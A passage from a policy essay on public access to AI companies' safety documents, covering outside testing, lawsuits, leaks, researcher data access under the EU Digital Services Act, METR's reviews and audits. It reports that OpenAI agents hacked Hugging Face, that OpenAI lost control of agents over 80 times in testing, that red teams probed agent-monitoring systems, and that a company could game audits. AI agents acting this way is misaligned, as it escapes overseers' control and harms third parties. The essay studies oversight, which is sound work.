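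None of these findings required information that would help an attacker or a rival. The Midas Project used policies and system cards, and the Australian researchers mostly needed a list of agencies. Similarly, if Norvane published its approval procedure, an employee or journalist who learned that only one manager had approved Tarn could point out that the company had promised two.

### Knowing where to test

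The Lisbon researcher could test Tarn herself through a paid account. If she already suspected a problem with Portuguese, 20 dangerous requests would probably be enough. Suppose she raises the alarm if at least four get through. With a filter that stops 68% of requests, she would raise it about 92% of the time. With a filter that stops 95%, she would raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time.

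Without that suspicion, she would have to search language by language, and testing 50 languages in the same way would take 1,000 requests. If the weakness might also depend on which of 20 subjects she asked about, she would need 20,000. Norvane would almost certainly close her account long before she finished that many. She could use Norvane's results by language to decide where to start.

Casper and colleagues (2024) give other reasons why querying a model is a poor substitute for better access. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, and good behaviour on those may not carry over to the rest. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, there are 10^100 possible sequences just 20 fragments long. The tester also cannot examine the system's parts separately. When Tarn refuses a request, the researcher can't tell whether the refusal came from the filter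 or the model itself.

Outside testing can still work well without documents when researchers have a good idea of where to look. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers suspected that the programs would do worse on some groups and built a set of photographs to check, so they did not need the companies' files. Documents help most with faults that nobody outside has thought to test for.

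The documents also help researchers understand why test results disagree. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. The research group Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. A full record of the first test would have shown how much each difference mattered.

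Repeating Norvane's filter test is harder, because the company has good reason to keep its 1,000 dangerous requests secret. But it could publish the languages, the number of requests in each, the scoring rules and the settings. A researcher who wrote her own requests and got 80% instead of 95% could then check whether she had tested a different mix of languages.

### Complaints, lawsuits and leaks

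People who sue in US federal courts must describe enough facts to make their claim plausible before they can demand the other side's internal documents. Published material can supply some of those facts.

Several lawsuits against OpenAI rely on what the company has published. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o harmed a vulnerable user, and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for OpenAI's products to be paused there until the company carries out the safety measures it has said are necessary, including its published framework. Such statements give a court evidence to consider, though they do not prove that a product caused harm.

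Other plaintiffs will find less to quote. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover topics such as fairness. The applicant whom the hiring tool rejected probably wouldn't find a published figure for how often Tarn misjudges women.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software put on sale from 9 December 2026, should make some of these cases easier. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. However, the directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, so it would not help the job applicant, and it applies only after someone has been harmed.

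When documents are closed, even law enforcement officials may have to start from leaks. On 4 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding answers (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In their letter, the state attorneys general (2026) cited "facts already in the public record", including press reports in which unnamed people familiar with the company said that monitoring systems had been disconnected and that tests had produced too much data for staff to follow.

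California went further, opening a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department later alleged in its complaint that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Officials used their legal powers to obtain this information, which no system card had contained, and the public learned of it because they included it in a lawsuit. A strict confidentiality rule might have prevented them from revealing it.

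Leaks are a poor substitute for publication. Readers can't check an anonymous account against the original record, and the insider who provides it may lose their job. A leaker may also be less careful than an official who redacts a document. Someone at Norvane who wanted to expose the weakness in Tarn's filter might give a journalist the whole test log, including the 32 Portuguese requests that got through. If Norvane published the approval procedure and redacted results, that employee might have less reason to leak the log.

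### Testing without permission

Norvane's terms of use would almost certainly forbid the Lisbon researcher's 20 requests to Tarn for help with weapons, so the company could close her account and perhaps sue her for breach of contract.

People investigating AI products have lost access to them. In late 2023, the film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him after the first results appeared online. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, which he published with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Midjourney banned those too.

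In the United States, testers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so merely breaking a website's terms is less likely to count as unauthorised access, but someone who returns under a new name after a ban takes a bigger risk. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether a test for unfair treatment or a weak filter counts as "security" research.

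The other law is the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not change. The office reconsiders exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

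In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit companies not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, either by letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers or by giving banned researchers a fair appeal. Several hundred people signed a letter supporting the idea.

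Companies have adopted parts of it. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to some research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes that pay people to report software faults, published standard wording that companies can use to authorise good-faith AI research. Wan and colleagues gave companies a point for disclosing their policy on legal action against such researchers. But these policies are voluntary, companies can usually change them, and no US statute yet appears to protect AI testers in general.

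The EU Code of Practice requires developers that have signed its safety chapter to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models with systemic risk, with some exceptions. Developers may not take legal action against these evaluators or close their accounts in retaliation for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must avoid misusing people's data, endangering the public or disrupting the service, and must follow the developer's procedure for reporting faults. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

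The Lisbon researcher would be safe under this rule only if Norvane had signed the Code and accepted her as an evaluator. Norvane must publish its criteria, but it still chooses the evaluators. A safe harbour also protects only testing, so it would not give her any of Norvane's records.

### Are the documents mostly marketing?

Sceptics can reply that outsiders lose little when documents are closed to them, because companies write public documents to impress customers. The fact sheet study supports this objection. One vendor promised to "revolutionize government operations", and another claimed to cut the time staff spent writing reports by 70 to 90%. A buyer might care about the time saved, but the figure gives no information about mistakes.

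Keeping technical files secret would not stop the marketing, though. Norvane would still advertise that its filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, and customers would have even less material to check that claim against. Publication can also turn a company's claim into a commitment that the state can enforce, as it does for safety frameworks under SB 53.

A standard form also makes omissions easier to see. Someone reading a single marketing brochure might not notice that it had no test results, but Kuehnert and colleagues could count 21 vendors that gave none in answer to the same question. They recommend that agencies use the fact sheets to start a conversation and rely on audits, trials and tests to judge quality. For instance, if a vendor says it manages bias through "mandatory human review", the agency can ask who reviews the decisions and how often they overrule the system.

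The better remedy for empty documents is to specify what they must contain. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish an annual audit of certain automated hiring tools. The audit must include an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If the hiring tool built on Tarn selected 30% of women and 50% of men, the firm would have to report a ratio of 0.6 for women and could not substitute a claim of "high accuracy".

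Precise documentation is of little use if companies can avoid publishing it. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the New York City law, because it lets employers decide whether their tool is covered. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one that did not comply. State auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

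## Whether graded access has worked in practice

Legislators and companies have both tried graded access. An EU law lets approved researchers obtain unpublished data from the largest online platforms, and AI companies let a few outside assessors read documents that the public can't see. The companies' arrangements have so far produced more findings, and produced them sooner, but a company can end its arrangement at any time.

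The table compares three arrangements on five questions.

| | Platform data under EU law | METR's reviews for Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the readers? | A national regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What do they see? | The data in an approved request | The full risk report, plus answers to questions | Some internal models, training processes and staff |
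| What may they publish? | Their results, which they must make free to read | A review that leaves out the redacted details | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Who can veto access? | The regulator. The company can only ask for changes. | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| How long does it take? | Up to 80 working days for a first decision | One month to more than two | Unclear, since the scheme began in November 2026 |

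### Researchers and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its Article 40 gives vetted researchers a right to unpublished data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The article does not cover AI models as such, but it is the closest legal precedent for what the Lisbon researcher wants from Norvane.

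Legislators adopted the act in October 2022, but researchers had to wait for the European Commission to write the detailed rules. The Commission adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October. National regulators began assessing the first applications that day, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community.

Applicants must show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose their funding and explain why they need the data to study a systemic risk, such as the spread of illegal content. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes the online portal that applicants use.

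The data can include results of tests that a platform ran on a new feature before launching it, which are very similar to the records Norvane holds. Platforms must also publish catalogues of their data. The European Commission explains in the rules that these catalogues need not be complete and do not limit what researchers may request. If Norvane had to publish such a catalogue, the Lisbon researcher might learn from it that results by language existed, and she could still request them if the catalogue left them out.

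Suppose Article 40 did cover Norvane, and that the company had its EU headquarters in Ireland. Her request would go through four steps:

1. She applies to the Irish regulator, or to the Portuguese one for a first assessment.
2. The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send Norvane a request for the data.
3. Norvane has 15 days to ask for a change. It must argue either that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must propose an alternative.
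4. The regulator rules on the change within 15 days.

Norvane would surely cite security, and might offer to show the researcher the results in a secure room or release them after repairing the filter. But it could not refuse outright or pick a friendlier researcher. She would also have to publish her conclusions, whereas people who read a company's file under the AI Act have no right to publish theirs.

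The main drawback is the wait. If everyone used all the time allowed, she would get an answer after nearly five months, mediation could add more, and Tarn might be close to retirement by then.

Real applications have moved slowly too. On 19 May 2026, more than six months after the portal opened, the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A complete application submitted on the first day should have had a decision by about early March, so regulators were apparently behind schedule. It is unclear how many applications they have approved since, and it is too early to judge the quality of the research.

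Part of the problem is that one office has to do so much of the work. The regulator in the country where a platform has its EU base makes the final decision on access, and many platforms are based in Ireland. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). It expected so many applications that its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to start with their own national regulator. Those regulators can do the first assessment, but the Irish office still makes the final decision. According to Mondaq, it also has to keep checking researchers after they get the data, and can end their access if they no longer meet the conditions.

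### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the act. About €40 million of this was for obstructing researchers. The rest was for misleading users about its blue verification badges and for keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements.

The researchers in that case wanted data that anyone can already see on a platform, such as posts and the number of times people shared them. Article 40 contains a second right, which covers this data. Researchers do not need a regulator's approval to use it, but they must meet the conditions on independence, funding, data security and purpose listed by the European Commission (2025). X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect this data automatically, and the Commission found that X's application process created unnecessary barriers.

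The fine shows that a company can be penalized for ignoring a right of access. But the Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so researchers waited two years for a ruling on data that was already public. A company might accept a €40 million fine to delay disclosing very embarrassing information for two years.

Even a company that cooperates can supply bad data. In 2018 Facebook agreed to share information with academics through a body called Social Science One. Three years later it admitted that a major dataset had left out about half of its American users, and some researchers had to redo their work. Facebook described this as a mistake. Norvane could also, by mistake or deliberately, send the Lisbon researcher a file that was missing some of the Portuguese tests. She couldn't tell unless someone could compare the file with Norvane's original logs.

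### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by November 2026. The first, a 2025 pilot, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic showed METR drafts with and without redactions, then gave it more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. According to METR (2025), both Anthropic's report and the review went through several revisions during the process.

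Those revisions probably improved the report, but they also made it harder for outsiders to tell what METR had contributed, because any fault that Anthropic corrected in a draft would never appear in public.

In 2026 METR found a good way to review a report that Anthropic was still revising. It reviewed the version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report that Anthropic shared on 11 February and a revised version from 3 March, then published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed (METR, 2026). It did the same for Anthropic's section on automated research, where it had objected to the staff survey with the miscounted answer. METR advised readers to use the original review because it described the report as Anthropic first submitted it. It expected Anthropic to change the public report as the updated review described, and promised another review if any other changes affected its opinion.

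If METR reviewed Norvane's risk assessment in this way, it might object in its first review that the company gave no results by language. In its second, it might note that Norvane had added them with the figures blacked out. A reader of both reviews would know that Norvane had left something out and that an outsider had noticed.

METR also tries to mark where its conclusions depend on unpublished evidence, which helps readers see which conclusions they can check themselves. METR had little objection to the redactions in the sabotage report, so the more important benefit of its access was probably the chance to ask questions.

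The reviews have had some influence. In November METR published its assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern in the field about how close companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI, and that some people called for new regulation. Readers could have that debate without seeing Anthropic's internal files, as long as someone they trusted read the files and published a conclusion.

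Reviews are slow here too, though delay is a smaller problem than under the Digital Services Act. METR published its sabotage reviews about a month after the first version. Its review of the automated research section came out in May, more than two months after the February report. For the August report, METR took at least seven weeks to review one section and nine to review another, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. METR evaluates some models before release, including Opus 5.5, but its reviews of risk reports have mostly come too late to affect the launch of the models they cover.

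In August, METR also disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, which bear on the worry about leaks. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believed they got no sensitive information in either case. This is mildly reassuring, but the incidents confirm that an organisation that reads several developers' secrets becomes a target.

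### How deep an audit can go

Reading a report and asking questions is a fairly shallow kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they must trust the company.

At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the second, they see more internal information, look at how the whole organisation manages risk and rely less on its word. The third and fourth levels involve continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The fourth would be strong enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty. The proposal recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

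A company could deceive its auditors, a risk Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Norvane could similarly give auditors a version of Tarn with a better Portuguese filter than the customer version has. An auditor who only sent requests to the model would be fooled, but one who could also read the training records and talk to the engineers might notice that the two versions differed.

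Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for such audits, as Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported. Companies have allowed several outside examinations since the proposal appeared in January 2026:

- In March a METR employee reported on three weeks spent trying to get past Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.
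- In the summer OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. METR published a detailed report in late August.
- In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses.

These examinations, and METR's document reviews, seem to fall between the first and second levels. Their findings are valuable, but none could have ruled out deliberate deception. The Hugging Face investigation also left doubts about how much the auditors had seen. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September about reports that the company might have limited the audit and that the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. The best evidence is in OpenAI's own logs, and OpenAI decides who can read them.

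### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside assessor usually depends on someone inside the company to find the right records and explain them. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it acted after an investigation. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety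 concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI has not published details of the violations.

The three researchers describe their firings differently. Korbak recalled OpenAI telling him orally, not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, who had worked on the same investigation and was also discussing with other companies how to keep AI systems monitorable, believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang's explanation instead concerns an executive's email, which she could access for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

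Outsiders cannot settle this. The researchers have been more specific than OpenAI, but a company may have legitimate reasons not to publish details of a personnel investigation. The accounts also conflict less than they appear to. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that staff were developing the policies for the investigation "in real time". Korbak might have thought he was following the rules as they stood while a manager sincerely thought he had broken them.

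Whoever is right, other staff at Norvane who read about the case might answer an assessor's questions as briefly as possible. SB 53 would give them little reassurance, since its whistleblower protection does not list outside assessors among the people an employee can safely tell.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but that has not happened. METR published its findings about OpenAI's monitoring systems three weeks after the dismissals became public, and in November OpenAI chose METR for a new programme.

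### Embedded assessors

The new programme grew out of promises made in September 2026, when Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors later that month, including one that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone published them.

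On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The assessors work in a secure space on the company's premises.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors had very narrow assignments. She said only two seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

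OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company for starting at all, voluntarily and with credible partners, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

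Critics of the approved list tend to overlook one advantage, which is that employees on it know they are allowed to talk to the assessor. Korbak apparently could not be sure of that. But a list chosen by the company will probably leave out the people with the most awkward things to say. At Norvane, the safety manager would be on it, while the engineer who noticed that only 2% of the filter's training examples were in Portuguese might not be. A rule that let any employee answer an assessor's questions, and clearly defined the few subjects they must not discuss, would protect both the manager and the engineer.

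### Bad design, weak enforcement or too little money

The weaknesses of the voluntary arrangements come mostly from their design. Altman's promise contained nothing that outsiders could enforce, so stricter enforcement would not help. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, define the work and can decline to renew it, so assessors have a reason to soften their criticism. The experts the Commission can appoint under its 2026 regulation avoid this problem, because a developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one.

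The Digital Services Act has a better design on this point, but its timetable suits academic studies of social media more than reviews of AI models that companies replace every few months. A regulator could save much of the 80 working days by approving researchers once, before any model comes out, and then deciding only whether each request is reasonable. Legislators also chose to give most of the final decisions to one country's regulator, and more money for that office would only partly make up for that choice.

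X's obstruction was a failure of enforcement. The rule was clear enough, and the Commission eventually applied it, but it took two years, which is too long for research on a product that changes every month. The missed deadlines for vetted researchers may also be a failure of enforcement, unless the regulators had too few staff.

A lack of money does not seem to limit METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But if Anthropic stopped sharing its reports, METR could not use that money to regain access. Smaller groups may be worse off financially, and a university department that gets access to a platform's data still has to pay for people to analyse it and a secure place to keep it.
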